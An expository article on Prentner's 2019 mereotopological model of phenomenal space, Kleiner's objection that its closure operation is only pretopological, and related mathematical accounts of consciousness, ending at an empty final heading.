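# Prentner's topological model of the structure of phenomenal experience

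## What the model was meant to explain

Prentner's topological model is a mathematical description of how the contents of a person's experience fit together. Robert Prentner, then working in philosophy at ETH Zürich, proposed it in *Consciousness and topologically structured phenomenal spaces* (2019, *Consciousness and Cognition* 70, 25–38). The model concerns phenomenal experience, which is experience as it is for the person who has it, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Prentner claims that the things that appear in experience, together with the relations between them, form a "phenomenal space", and that its structure can be described using mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, and topology. Topology is the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness, connection and boundaries without using distances. He wants to use these tools to make precise the unity of consciousness,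 meaning that whatever a person experiences at one time, she experiences together, as one whole. The work is theoretical. In the abstract, Prentner describes a formal model and an argument for it from phenomenology, the systematic study of first-person experience in the tradition of Edmund Husserl, but mentions no experiment.

### The unity of consciousness

A woman frying onions hears the oil hiss, smells the onions, feels the warm handle of the pan and half follows the news on a radio behind her. If four people each had one of these experiences, none of them would have the combined experience that she has. The philosopher Tim Bayne opens *The Phenomenal Field* with William James's remark that consciousness is of a "teeming multiplicity of objects and relations", and adds that it nevertheless remains unified. Some philosophers think that consciousness is necessarily unified, others that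 it is only typically so.

A more precise version is called the unity thesis, which Prentner lists among his keywords. In the wording that Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig quote in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023), a person who has any set of phenomenal states at one time also has a further state that "subsumes" each of them. If the woman hears the hiss and smells the onions, there is also something it is like for her to do both at once. "Subsumes" can naturally be read as "has as a part", which leads to mereology. But the thesis guarantees only that a whole exists. Unrelated sensations would satisfy it if one further sensation subsumed them all, whereas the sensations in the woman's experience of her kitchen are related to one another.

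Prentner therefore looks for more structure and names three features of unity that a formal model should capture: environmental embedding, mutual constraint between local and global representations, and a top-down process of object formation. The abstract gives each only a phrase. He explains much of the thinking behind them at greater length in a paper from the year before, Prentner (2018), in *Process Metaphysics of Consciousness*, though he does not use the kitchen example.

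Embedding is perhaps the easiest to notice. The woman experiences herself at the centre of a kitchen, with the stove in front of her, the radio behind her and, beyond the door, a hallway that she is not thinking about but would be startled to find missing. In the 2018 paper Prentner writes that consciousness seems to involve the experience of being centred and directed toward one's environment. He connects this with research on embodied cognition, which treats brain, body and surroundings as one system of feedback loops. He also draws a comparison with a living cell. A membrane separates the cell from its surroundings, but we usually explain changes inside the cell by something outside it, and its movements by something inside it. Because such a boundary also relates the two sides it separates, a model of embedding needs a way to represent boundaries.

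Local and global contents also constrain each other. The hiss alone could be rain on the window, but with a hot pan in front of her the woman hears it as oil. Here the whole scene determines what one of its parts is. A part can also change the whole scene. A faint smell of burning can turn it into an emergency that no longer includes the news. Prentner discusses a related causal idea, "circular causality", in which molecules make up a larger system whose behaviour in turn limits what the molecules can do.

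The top-down formation of objects is the most contentious of the three. In a familiar picture of perception, the sense organs deliver signals and the brain assembles them into a pan, a radio and eventually a kitchen. Prentner calls such accounts compositional, because they put parts before wholes. A decompositional account starts from the whole and explains how it divides into parts. He cites the neurologist Jason Brown, whose "microgenetic" theory holds that percepts arise when a primordial mental state differentiates. On this theory, external stimuli restrict how the state can divide, rather than supplying the building blocks of percepts. This is also how a process that runs from whole to part can allow constraint in both directions.

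If the whole comes first, we have to explain why the scene divides into a pan and a radio rather than along other lines, but not how separate sensations combine. Introspection can't easily decide between the two accounts, because the pan is already a separate object for the woman by the time she attends to it. Brown bases his case on clinical findings and the development of the brain. Prentner's phenomenological case for the feature needs support of that kind if it is to be a claim about how perception works, and not only about how a finished experience seems.

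### Parts, wholes and overlap

Mereology and phenomenology both have roots in Husserl's work. *The Mereology of Thermodynamic Equilibrium* (2021), which applies mereology to physics, traces early work on the theory to Husserl in 1900 and 1901 and to the logician Stanisław Leśniewski in 1916. The basic relation is parthood, written x ≤ y for "x is part of y". The weakest standard system, which *The Axiomatic Foundation of Space in GFO* (2011) presents as ground mereology, has three rules: everything is part of itself, two things that are parts of each other are the same thing, and a part of a part is a part of the whole. The first rule sounds odd but is convenient, and logicians use "proper part" for a part that is not the whole thing.

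The last rule, transitivity, can conflict with the ordinary use of "part". Prentner points out that a little finger is part of a body, and a body is part of a person, yet it seems odd to conclude that the finger is part of the person. People use "part" in several senses, and a formal theory has to use only one of them.

Two things overlap when they share a part:

x ∘ y if and only if there is some z with z ≤ x and z ≤ y.

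Everything overlaps itself, and if x overlaps y, then y overlaps x. But x can overlap y, and y can overlap z, without x overlapping z. For example, the left half of the woman's view overlaps a broad strip down the middle, and the strip overlaps the right half, but the two halves have no part in common. Textbooks usually start with parthood and define overlap from it, as here. Prentner's model starts with overlap and derives parthood from it.

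A space is a set of elements, so any such model seems compositional from the start, with parts coming before wholes. Prentner's vocabulary suggests that he saw this difficulty. He describes the phenomenal space as a set of "quasi-elementary and extended entities", and his keywords include "quasi-analysis", Rudolf Carnap's term from the 1920s for a way of finding structure in experience. Carnap treated each momentary experience as an indivisible whole and recovered what look like its components, such as a colour, from its similarities to other experiences. An element in this sense is a whole that has not yet been differentiated into parts. Prentner also outlines a calculus of projectors to account for change, since he holds that the structure of phenomenal space is ultimately dynamical. The term "projector" is familiar from quantum physics, where a projection recovers the state of a part from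 the state of the total system.

Describing an experience only in terms of parts and wholes leaves out whether the parts touch. Suppose the woman cuts an onion in two. The halves make up the same sum whether they are pressed together or lie at opposite ends of the board. Prentner had already suggested in 2018 adding the topological concept of connectedness to parthood to obtain a "mereo-topological model".

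### Closeness without distance

A topological space is a set X together with a choice of which subsets of X count as closed. The choice must meet three conditions: the empty set and X itself are closed, the points common to any collection of closed sets form a closed set, and two closed sets joined together make a closed set. A subset is open when the rest of X is closed. On the number line with its usual topology, the interval [0, 1], which includes both endpoints, is closed. The interval (0, 1), which excludes them, is not closed, because every open interval around 0 or 1 contains points of (0, 1).

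The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the smallest closed set that contains A. Informally, it adds to A every point that touches A, so that cl((0, 1)) = [0, 1]. Closure obeys four axioms, which carry the name of the Polish mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski:

1. The empty set gains nothing: cl(∅) = ∅.
2. A set lies within its closure: A ⊆ cl(A).
3. The closure of a union is the union of the closures: cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B).
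4. Closing twice equals closing once: cl(cl(A)) = cl(A).

If A = (0, 1) and B = (1, 2), their union lacks the points 0, 1 and 2. Closing the union adds these points and gives [0, 2]. Closing each interval first and then joining [0, 1] to [1, 2] gives the same set. Closing [0, 2] again adds nothing.

Conversely, any operation on subsets that obeys all four axioms defines a topological space, whose closed sets are exactly those the operation leaves unchanged. So anyone who builds a closure operation out of relations between experiences can tell whether it is the closure of a topology by checking the four axioms.

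Some operations obey the first three axioms but break the fourth, idempotence. One such operation on the line adds to a set every point at most one unit away from it. It turns [0, 1] into [−1, 2], a second application gives [−2, 3], and the set keeps growing with each repetition. Mathematicians call a space with such an operation pretopological. *Learning Pretopological Spaces to Model Complex Propagation Phenomena* (2018) uses operations that need not be idempotent to describe how something spreads from an initial set.

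Closure can be used to define the two notions needed for the kitchen example, boundary and connectedness. The boundary of A consists of the points that lie both in the closure of A and in the closure of everything outside A. For (0, 1), these are the points 0 and 1. A set is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty pieces such that neither contains a point of the other's closure. The interval (0, 2) is connected. Removing the point 1 disconnects it, because this leaves the pieces (0, 1) and (1, 2), and neither contains a point of the other's closure. Neither definition uses length, so stretching the line until (0, 1) becomes (0, 1000) preserves every boundary and every connection.

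This is why topology is a natural choice for experience. The woman can tell that the pan has an edge, that the hiss goes on without a gap and that the yellow of the onions shades continuously into brown. But she could not put a number on how far the smell of the onions is from the sound of the radio. Colour is the best case for measurement, since scientists have built detailed colour spaces with distances in them. Even there, as Kleiner (2019) notes in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, different people can compare the ordering of the distances (whether this pair of colours differs more than that pair) but not their numerical values.

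However, topology also discards the ordering of similarities. Orange looks more like red than like green, but no topology can express this by itself, because stretching the space can reverse the ordering without changing any closure. The method therefore suits edges and continuity better than degrees of similarity.

An older objection comes from within phenomenology, where Husserl emphasised that consciousness lacks the exactness of mathematical objects. Prentner (2026) acknowledges this in *Categorical AI phenomenology*, a later paper that applies the project to artificial systems, and presents his mathematics there as an extension of Husserl's insights, not a translation of them. Topology partly avoids the objection because it does not require exact sizes, but it does require exact membership, since a point either belongs to a closure or does not. The outer edge of the woman's field of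 vision fades out, so it is far from clear that any particular spot is the last one she sees.

### Many transitions in place of one leap

Prentner also has a larger aim, which is to address the relation of mind and matter. Discussions of that relation usually start with the hard problem of consciousness, the question of how physical, chemical or biological facts could account for there being something it is like to smell onions. Put this way, the problem is to get from brain processes to experience in a single step. In the 2018 paper, Prentner argued that the problem is ill-conceived because it treats experience as a stock of intrinsic qualities without structure, when much of what puzzles people about consciousness concerns structure.

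In place of the leap, Prentner's 2019 paper offers a view of consciousness as "a series of transitions between structured layers of experience". In the kitchen, the series might start with a background that the woman is not yet conscious of, then move to an undivided scene, then to the stove and the radio as separate things, and then to the handle of the pan. Each transition decomposes phenomenal space into objects with definite topological properties. He suggests that one could then approach the mind-matter problem by relating those objects to agents embedded in an environment. In a lecture abstract circulated by the Seminar Mind-Matter Relation in November 2018, he had presented this as a point of method that shifts attention from a puzzle about what exists to "a problem of description", which current science seems able to handle.

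The model may not have removed the leap, because its layers are layers of experience, so the series begins with experience already there. A complete account of the transitions would explain how a pan comes to appear in the woman's experience of her kitchen, but not why there is anything it is like to stand in a kitchen at all. Prentner answered this separately from the model, in the second half of the same lecture. He argued that physicalist naturalism cannot account for experience, and proposed that nature is made of processes, with experience as a primitive concept. He has since kept the descriptive project apart from such claims. According to ShanghaiTech University's *Mathematized phenomenology* (2025), a news report on a follow-up paper, his goal is to investigate what consciousness does, including how experiences relate and form structures, rather than what it ultimately is. A physicalist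 could accept the whole topological description of the kitchen and still reject the idea that experience is basic to nature.

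## From overlapping experiences to a space, and whether that space is topological

Prentner builds his phenomenal space from a single relation, overlap. Kleiner restates the steps in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* as an example within a general framework, and objects in a footnote that they do not produce the topology Prentner claimed. The definitions below come from Kleiner's restatement, so their consequences apply to Prentner's own model only if the restatement is faithful. Kleiner, who has a different purpose, reads overlap as similarity, whereas in mereology it means sharing a part. The mathematics is the same on both readings, because it requires only that everything overlaps itself and that if x overlaps y, then y overlaps x.

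### From overlap to closure

The model starts with a set of items that appear in an experience, such as the pan, its handle and the stove. The experience itself settles which of them overlap. Three definitions then build on one another:

1. Parthood: x is part of y (x ≤ y) if everything that overlaps x also overlaps y.
2. Connection: x and y are connected if some item z overlaps both of them, and every part of z overlaps x or y.
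3. Closure: the closure of a set A contains every item that is connected to a member of A.

By the first definition, the handle is part of the pan if everything in the woman's experience that overlaps the handle also overlaps the pan. Two of the three rules of ground mereology follow from this definition. The third, that two things which are parts of each other are the same thing, has to be assumed. If an experience contained only the pan and its handle, each would overlap both, so each would count as part of the other. The two are distinct in the model only if a further item, such as the rim, overlaps the pan but not the handle, so what counts as a part depends on what else the person experiences.

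Starting from overlap also means that two items can overlap without sharing a part. For example, the left two thirds of the woman's view overlap the right two thirds in a strip down the middle. If she has not picked out the strip as an item, it is not in the set, so it is not part of anything. The textbook definition of overlap rules this case out. Allowing it may be an advantage for Prentner, since on his account wholes come first and a shared region would become a part only once experience has divided finely enough to distinguish it.

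Connection is meant to include contact as well as overlap. Items that overlap are always connected, because x itself can serve as z. Items can also be connected if they touch but share no part, like the two halves of a cut onion pressed together. A slice that straddles the cut can serve as z, because it overlaps both halves and every part of it overlaps one half or the other. If the halves lie at opposite ends of the board, a strip that reaches from one to the other can't serve as z, because it includes some bare board, which overlaps neither half.

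This works only if the set contains no scattered items. If the woman still experiences the separated halves as one thing, "the onion", with no parts outside the two halves, then the onion can serve as z and the halves count as connected despite the gap between them. By the same reasoning, if every two items had a sum, meaning an item such that anything overlapping it also overlaps at least one of the two, then everything would be connected to everything else. The model therefore can't accept such sums without restriction, as classical mereology does.

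The unity thesis comes close to requiring joint experiences, since it calls for a state that subsumes both the hiss and the smell of the onions. A joint experience of just the hiss and the smell would connect them. The experience of the whole kitchen also satisfies the thesis, but it doesn't connect the two because it has many other parts. So the model fits the thesis only if "subsumes" allows for wholes with other contents. Which items are connected depends on which wholes a person experiences. This is a clear case of the global constraining the local, the second of the three features Prentner wanted to capture.

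### Why closing twice adds more

Closure in this sense meets the first three Kuratowski axioms, because nothing is connected to a member of the empty set, every item is connected to itself, and an item connected to a member of A ∪ B is connected to a member of A or to a member of B. Kleiner's objection concerns the fourth axiom, idempotence, which does not follow from the definitions. Without idempotence, the result is a pretopology.

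A small invented example shows the failure. Its items are three patches of colour in a row (1, 2 and 3) and the neighbouring pairs 12 and 23. Two items overlap when they share a patch.

| Item | Overlaps | Has as parts | Is connected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 12 | 1 | 1, 2, 12, 23 |
| 2 | 2, 12, 23 | 2 | all five |
| 3 | 3, 23 | 3 | 2, 3, 12, 23 |
| 12 | 1, 2, 12, 23 | 1, 2, 12 | all five |
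| 23 | 2, 3, 12, 23 | 2, 3, 23 | all five |

Patches 1 and 2 share nothing, but the pair 12 connects them. Patches 1 and 3 are not connected, because no item overlaps both. Adding the whole row 123 as a sixth item would not change this, because its part 2 overlaps neither patch. The closure of {1} is therefore {1, 2, 12, 23}. Closing again adds 3, because 3 is connected to 2. In a row of six patches with their five neighbouring pairs, closing {1} once reaches patch 2, closing twice reaches patch 4, and closing three times includes every item.

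How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A pretopology still has usable boundaries. In the five-item example, the boundary of {1} is {1, 2, 12, 23}, which leaves out the far patch, as it should. Idempotence may even be the wrong requirement. Kleiner reads overlap as similarity, and a pale yellow resembles a slightly darker one, which resembles a gold, and so on to brown. If closure adds whatever is close to a shade, closing a second time should add more, unless pale yellow is already close to brown.

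In *Artistic Mediation in Mathematized Phenomenology* (2024), Prentner and Dobson reject what they call a naive approach, which searches the mathematician's toolkit for a model that fits the apparent features of experience. They want the mathematics to be grounded in experience itself. By that standard, the fourth axiom needs a phenomenological reason, and the shades of yellow suggest that there isn't one. Kleiner's objection then leaves the construction intact, but the resulting space should be called pretopological rather than topological. The 2018 abstract for the Seminar Mind-Matter Relation gives Prentner's claim as being that phenomenal spaces are "topologically structured", and general theorems about topological spaces do not automatically carry over to pretopological ones.

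### A repair that loses the structure

Any closure operation that meets the first three axioms still gives a topology if only the sets it leaves unchanged count as closed. The consequences below are worked out from the definitions above and come from neither author.

Suppose that a set F is closed in this sense and contains x. Everything connected to x is in the closure of F, and so in F. Repeating this step shows that F contains every item that a chain of connections links to x. Conversely, any set made up of complete groups of chain-linked items is closed. The repaired topology therefore depends only on which items are linked by chains. In the five-item example, chains link all the items, so the only closed sets are the empty set and the whole. If an isolated patch 4 is added, there are four closed sets: the empty set, {4}, the original five items, and all six.

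If consciousness is unified, in the sense that a total experience w has every item as a part, then every item overlaps w, and a chain of two steps through w links any two items. The only closed sets are therefore the empty set and the whole space. This is the trivial topology, which every nonempty set has. The repair thus removes the structure of unified experiences, which the model was supposed to describe.

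A trivial topology would provide little of what Prentner wanted. The closure of any non-empty set would be the entire space, so the boundary of the pan would include the radio, the hallway and everything else in the experience. The topology also couldn't distinguish between unified experiences that contained equally many items. Prentner and Dobson explain that two spaces are topologically the same if they are homeomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching between them preserves closed sets in both directions. Any one-to-one matching between two trivial spaces does this, so an evening at a concert would have the same topology as the kitchen if both had the same number of items.

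It is reasonable to exclude the total experience from the items on the grounds that it is the space itself, but this doesn't help much. The five-item example has no total item, and its topology is still trivial because its neighbours touch. With this restriction, the topology is non-trivial only if the experience divides into pieces that no chain of neighbours connects, and such an experience would be a poor example of unity.

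The trouble arises because connection is symmetric. If x is connected to y, then y is connected to x, so the complement of every closed set is also closed. Parthood, which the model already includes, avoids this because it has a direction. Suppose the closure of a set adds all the parts of its members. All four axioms then hold, because everything is part of itself and a part of a part is a part. In the five-item example, the closure of {12} is {1, 2, 12}, the boundary of {12} is {1, 2}, and {1} is closed. If the whole row is added as a sixth item, {1} remains closed, so this topology is compatible with unity.

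But this topology contains exactly the same information as the parthood relation. It can therefore represent contact, which was the reason for adding topology to mereology, only through items such as 12 that straddle a join. It also does not use the connection relation, so it replaces Prentner's construction rather than correcting it.

### Projectors and change

The construction so far describes a single moment, with a fixed set of items and fixed overlaps. In the 2019 abstract, Prentner leaves change to a separate tool, the projector-based calculus, which he mentions in one clause. He gives a fuller idea of what he means by projection in *Bewusstsein und Beziehung* ("Consciousness and Relation"), an outline for a German book, posted as a preprint in 2022. There he develops a decompositional approach called projective mereology, in which the contents of perception are parts of consciousness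 in the sense that they are projections of it, not bundles that add up to it. Each projection presents an undivided multiplicity, in distorted form, as a single object.

Prentner illustrates the process with waking up. A person smells coffee, the first sunlight irritates her eyes, and thoughts and objects gradually take shape. He describes this as a transition within consciousness, and thinks that consciousness arises here only in a figurative sense. This description matches the "series of transitions" in the 2019 paper, but it does not establish that the 2019 calculus had the same form.

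A projector is a linear operation P that gives the same result applied twice as applied once, PP = P. For example, projecting a shadow that is already on the ground onto the ground again changes nothing. The closure operation lacks this property, which is called idempotence.

Prentner concludes from projective mereology that a part of a part need not be a part of the whole. In his example, a stone is a part-object of a perception, and the perception belongs to consciousness, yet he denies that the stone is a genuine part of consciousness. A calculation, again not Prentner's, shows how projection can have this effect. Let a = (1, 0) be an arrow of length 1 that points east. Its perpendicular projection onto the north-east line is b = (½, ½), and the projection of b onto the north line is c = (0, ½). So c is a projection of b, and b is a projection of a, but c is not a projection of a, because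 projecting a directly onto the north line gives zero.

The order of the steps also matters. Projecting onto the north line first leaves nothing for the second step. Polarising filters behave similarly. Two filters at right angles block all the light, but a third placed diagonally between them lets some through. Projection would understandably appeal to someone who wants to model change, because the result depends on the earlier steps. But a perpendicular projection never makes an arrow longer, so it suits the narrowing of attention from the stove to the handle better than the return to the whole kitchen. Quantum theory has a separate law for how states evolve between measurements, and a calculus of experience would probably need something comparable.

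Projective parts also fit badly with the parts defined earlier. When parthood is defined by overlap, a part of a part is always a part of the whole, but projective mereology allows exceptions. If the 2019 calculus used projections in the later sense, the phenomenal space and its dynamics use two different notions of "part", and the model needs a rule that relates them.

### Prentner's later versions

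Prentner does not seem to have replied to Kleiner directly. The *Publications* list on his website has no title up to 2025 that reads as a reply or a correction, though he could have addressed the point in a paper on something else. In 2024, he and Dobson still called topology a "concrete proposal" for mathematizing phenomenology because it allows one to speak of regions. They listed it alongside measurability, which allows one to assign probabilities to experiences, and category theory, which they considered the most abstract of the three.

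The following year he published "Mathematized phenomenology and the science of consciousness" in the journal *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. According to ShanghaiTech University's news report, the paper contains a mereological "toy model" that uses sets and relations to show how parts of an experience connect into a whole. The university calls the model preliminary groundwork for more sophisticated tools such as category theory. Separately, Prentner uses topology to model intentionality, the directedness of consciousness toward an object, as a fusion of several perspectives. When someone sees a cup, for instance, she grasps its possible use along with its shape.

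On this account, the 2025 toy model is a theory of parts and wholes and is not presented as a topological space. That would be a sensible way to weaken the claim, since Kleiner's objection does not affect the mereological half of the 2019 construction. But the university's report gives no definitions, so it is unclear from the report whether the toy model still derives parthood from overlap, or whether the topology of intentionality rests on a closure operation that satisfies the fourth axiom.

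In *Categorical AI phenomenology*, which Prentner presents as an elaboration of his work on phenomenal spaces, he links any two states whose similarity reaches a chosen threshold, collects the groups in which every state is linked to every other, and orders these groups by inclusion. From this structure one can calculate Betti numbers, which count topological features such as separate pieces (β₀) and loops (β₁). The calculation needs no closure operation on the states, so it does not matter that two states can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other.

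Prentner treats a fall of β₀ to 1 as a sign that separate components have merged into a unified structure. If one draws a link between every two connected items in the 2019 model, β₀ counts the groups of items joined by chains of links, which is all that the repaired topology records. The later method can also count loops. Four states in a ring, each similar only to its two neighbours, and four states in a row both have β₀ = 1, but β₁ is 1 for the ring and 0 for the row. The repaired topology would be trivial in both cases. However, a fifth state similar to all four would fill the loop and bring β₁ back to 0, so even in the later method an item related to everything else removes structure that the model could otherwise detect.

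## How the model fits with other mathematical accounts of experience

Prentner's phenomenal space is one of many attempts to describe experience mathematically. The Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science (AMCS), an international group of scientists and philosophers, promotes such attempts as a complement to non-mathematical research. It was founded in 2021, according to The Quantum Record's *Science Probes the Frontiers of Quantum and Mathematical Consciousness*, and its constitution is dated 8 January of that year. By 2024, more than 200 researchers had joined the community it represents, according to Kleiner's *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness* (2024). Kleiner and Prentner are both members and list the association as an affiliation on their papers.

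The Bamberg Mathematical Consciousness Science Initiative (BAMΞ) held four workshops on mathematical phenomenology between November 2025 and March 2026, with nearly 500 registered participants. It invited Prentner to speak, along with Tim Ludwig and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, whose work is discussed below.

### Why satisfying the axioms is not enough

In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig raise a more general problem than idempotence. This problem would remain even if Prentner's construction met every axiom of a topology. They find that earlier proposals, including Prentner's, rely on a two-part condition. The elements of the structure must correspond to aspects of experience, such as a colour or a smell, and the axioms must hold. They consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, because incompatible structures can satisfy it for any set of aspects.

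Three aspects of the woman's experience in her kitchen are the hiss, the smell and the warmth of the handle. In the discrete topology, all eight subsets are closed, so closure never adds anything and no aspect touches another. In a second topology, only four sets are closed: the empty set, {hiss}, {smell, warmth} and the whole. The closure of {smell} then includes the warmth. Both topologies have the same elements and satisfy every axiom, but the smell touches the warmth only in the second. One can construct either topology without knowing anything about her experience.

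The condition also permits arbitrary redefinition. If a distance function describes how different two colours look, doubling every distance gives another function that satisfies the condition. One can even use a function that violates an axiom, such as the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and drop that axiom from the list.

Prentner's construction is less arbitrary than these examples because the closure comes from overlaps that the experience itself determines. But the same overlaps support two topologies, one based on chains of connection and one on parthood, and the axioms don't establish which one is correct.

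Kleiner and Ludwig's remedy relies on variations, which are changes from one experience to another. A person can imagine them, as in Husserl's method, or an experimenter can produce them. A structure belongs to experience only if experience contains a matching aspect that changes exactly when a variation fails to preserve the structure. Suppose a variation v takes the aspects b₁, …, bₘ to v(b₁), …, v(bₘ). For a relation R, an aspect a matches R if, for all variations and all aspects that stand in R:

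v changes a relative to b₁, …, bₘ if and only if v does not preserve R for b₁, …, bₘ.

To change a relative to these aspects means that a held of them before the variation but does not hold of their replacements.

Kleiner and Ludwig illustrate this with three colour chips, one of which serves as a reference. Suppose the reference is orange and the others are green and red. Green looks less like orange than red does, and the viewer experiences this difference in similarity. If the green and red chips swap places, the relation no longer holds between the chips in their original order, and the viewer no longer experiences it in that order. If blue replaces green and yellow replaces red, the relation and the experience of it both remain. The ordering of similarities therefore passes the test, although it is lost in a topological description. A distance function with all its values doubled would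 pass only if experience had a separate aspect corresponding to it, which it may not.

### A topology from the unity thesis

Kleiner and Ludwig also find a topology that passes their test. Suppose the woman experiences a set X of aspects together. According to the unity thesis, there is also something it is like to have them all at once, which Kleiner and Ludwig treat as an additional aspect, a_X. If a variation removes a member of X or replaces it with something outside X, a_X no longer holds. If every replacement stays within X, a_X still holds. So a_X changes exactly when the variation does not preserve X, and X counts as a structure of her experience.

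Kleiner and Ludwig must still show that the sets with a unity aspect form a topology. Not every set of aspects can have one, because adding a_X to X would produce a new set with its own unity aspect, and so on without end. They therefore limit the thesis to sets that a person experiences as unified. The only such sets they identify are the regions of the visual field. The whole field is a region, and it seems to them that the intersection of any regions and the union of any two are also regions. The empty set has no members to unify, so they include it by stipulation.

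This supports Prentner's idea that unity and topology belong together, and Kleiner and Ludwig call his construction an important first step. But it does not show that the construction itself works, because their argument does not use overlap or connection, and they check the axioms for positions in the visual field, not for the hiss or the smell.

The two approaches also conflict over scattered regions. If the union of any two regions is a region, then the patches occupied by the pan and by a clock on the far wall together form one region. Prentner's model can't allow this, because unrestricted unions would connect every pair of regions. Introspection doesn't clearly support Kleiner and Ludwig. The woman can attend to the pan and the clock at once, but it is doubtful that she experiences their two patches as a single region.

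Even if the axioms hold, the resulting topology may be wrong. Suppose the visual field has finitely many positions and each is a region by itself. Every set of positions is then a union of regions, so the topology is discrete and no position touches its neighbour. To avoid this, one must assume infinitely many positions or deny that every position is a region. Kleiner and Ludwig concede that visual experience may contain regions but no positions. That would suit Prentner's "extended entities" better than a space of points would.

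### Spots, qualia and measured similarities

Three other accounts start from different elements. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (Haun and Tononi, 2019) analyses the experience of space. In 2022, the mathematician Pedro Resende proposed a topological space of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) combines parts and wholes with measurements of similarity.

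| Account | Elements | Basic relations | Derived from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prentner's 2019 model | Items that appear in an experience | Overlap | Parthood, connection, closure |
| Haun and Tononi | Spots of any size | Connection, fusion, inclusion | Regions, locations, sizes, boundaries, distances |
| Resende's 2022 model | Qualia | Falling under a concept; operations on qualia | A model of an observer |
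| Lee-Youngzie and colleagues | Narrow and broad aspects of an experience | Subsumption; measured dissimilarity | A topology and conditions for unity |

Haun and Tononi work within integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies each experience with the structure of causes and effects in a physical system. They start from an empty canvas such as the night sky. One can pick out spots anywhere in it, from a single star to the whole sky, and they hold that the spots are there whether or not anything marks them. The canvas feels extended because of three relations:

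- Connection: any spot partly overlaps another spot such that their intersection is also a spot.
- Fusion: any spot partly overlaps another spot such that their union is also a spot.
- Inclusion: any spot includes another spot or lies within one.

Connection in this sense requires a shared part, unlike Prentner's relation of the same name.

The remaining features of space follow. The location of a spot is the set of spots that include it, much as an address places a house within a street and a town. Its size is the number of spots it includes, and its boundary consists of the smallest spots connected to it. The distance between two spots is given by the smallest spot that they both extend to. Haun and Tononi's account therefore includes distance, which Prentner's model lacks. But they share his reluctance to admit every possible sum of parts. For them, a part must exist as a component of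 the experience.

They tested whether a physical system could have this structure by simulating a row of eight on-off units, each linked to itself and its neighbours. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 had causes and effects that did not reduce to those of smaller groups, and 118 of these satisfied connection. A network with the same number of units and links, wired almost at random, had 153 such groups, but only one fully satisfied connection and none satisfied fusion. The spatial pattern therefore depends on the grid-like wiring. The simulation can't show that a grid with this pattern has experience, because that conclusion depends on IIT's claim that experience and causal structure are identical.

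The account predicts that changing the links between neurons in people's visual cortex should warp the space they experience, even if the neurons' activity stays the same. Haun and Tononi describe an experiment that tried to alter such links by repeatedly showing people points of light at two positions at the same time. Afterwards, points further apart looked closer together than before. This fits the prediction, though the training might instead have changed how people judged distance. Prentner's 2019 model has no comparable connection to the brain. IIT researchers are still developing the account. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) contrasts the static "here" and "there" of space with the feeling of time, in which moments point away from themselves.

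Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, treat spots as open sets, so that an extended canvas corresponds to a topological space. This is a stronger claim than Haun and Tononi's, which requires only that each spot fuse with some other spot. In a topology, the union of any two open sets is open, so two stars at opposite edges of the sky would make up one spot, which raises the problem of scattered regions again. Haun and Tononi say only that extendedness shares some aspects with topological spaces.

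In Resende's model, the points are qualia and the open sets are concepts that apply to them. He requires the space to be "sober", a technical condition under which the open sets determine the points, so two qualia can't fall under exactly the same concepts. He adds operations to represent subjective time and logical abstraction, and presents the whole structure as analogous to a space of physical measurements. The topology is part of his definition, so he avoids the difficulty Prentner had in deriving one. But Kleiner and Ludwig include his proposal among those that rely on the two-part condition, and their question about what changes in experience when the topology changes applies to it.

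### Adding measurements to parts and wholes

Prentner's model and Haun and Tononi's both describe experience in terms of parts and wholes, which leaves out what the parts feel like. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues try to fill this gap. Similarity judgements give some of the missing information, because they place red nearer to orange than to blue, but they don't show how a colour fits into a whole experience.

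Lee-Youngzie and colleagues use subsumption to describe parts and wholes. The experience of a coloured shape subsumes the experience of its colour, and subsumption is transitive. Any such relation yields an Alexandroff topology. This is essentially the parthood topology of the previous section, apart from a choice about which sets to call open and which closed.

A presheaf attaches data to each region of a space and specifies how to restrict the data to any smaller region. In the example that Lee-Youngzie and colleagues propose, the data come from similarity judgments. A person sees two striped patterns on each trial, one in each half of her visual field. She judges how different the trials look, first attending to the whole field, then to each half, and then to the vertical midline that the halves share. Each task produces a table of dissimilarities between 0 and 1.

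The data for the two halves are compatible if they give the same result when restricted to the midline. A presheaf is a sheaf if compatible data always combine into exactly one set of data for the whole, whose restrictions are the original data. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues propose compatibility as the condition for binding experiences into a unified one. They apply it to binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and perception alternates between the two. On their account, the views disagree where the eyes' fields overlap, so they can't combine into one stable view.

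The framework also offers a way to measure how local and global contents constrain each other, a relationship Prentner described. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller among large discs than among small ones, even to someone who attends only to that disc. To detect such effects, Lee-Youngzie and colleagues suggest also measuring each striped pattern shown alone. If the separate measurements do not combine to give the measurement of the pair, the two patterns influence each other.

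However, one of their definitions seems too strict. Citing evidence that attention exaggerates differences, they require two trials to be at least as dissimilar when a person attends to a part as when she attends to the whole. Suppose two trials have the same pattern on the left and different patterns on the right. They look different as wholes, but they should look nearly identical to someone attending to the left half. This violates the requirement, so the step from the whole to the left half is not a permitted restriction. The definition would need to allow for differences outside the attended part.

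So far this is a proposal for experiments. The example covers two regions, one sense and a single moment, and few studies have compared the felt quality of whole scenes with that of their parts. Different ways of collecting similarity judgements can also produce different structures. *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures* (Dietz and Robinson, 2026), by two of the proposal's co-authors, addresses the statistics and presents sheaves as a way to model experience that is coherent to varying degrees.

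### Why Prentner turned to category theory

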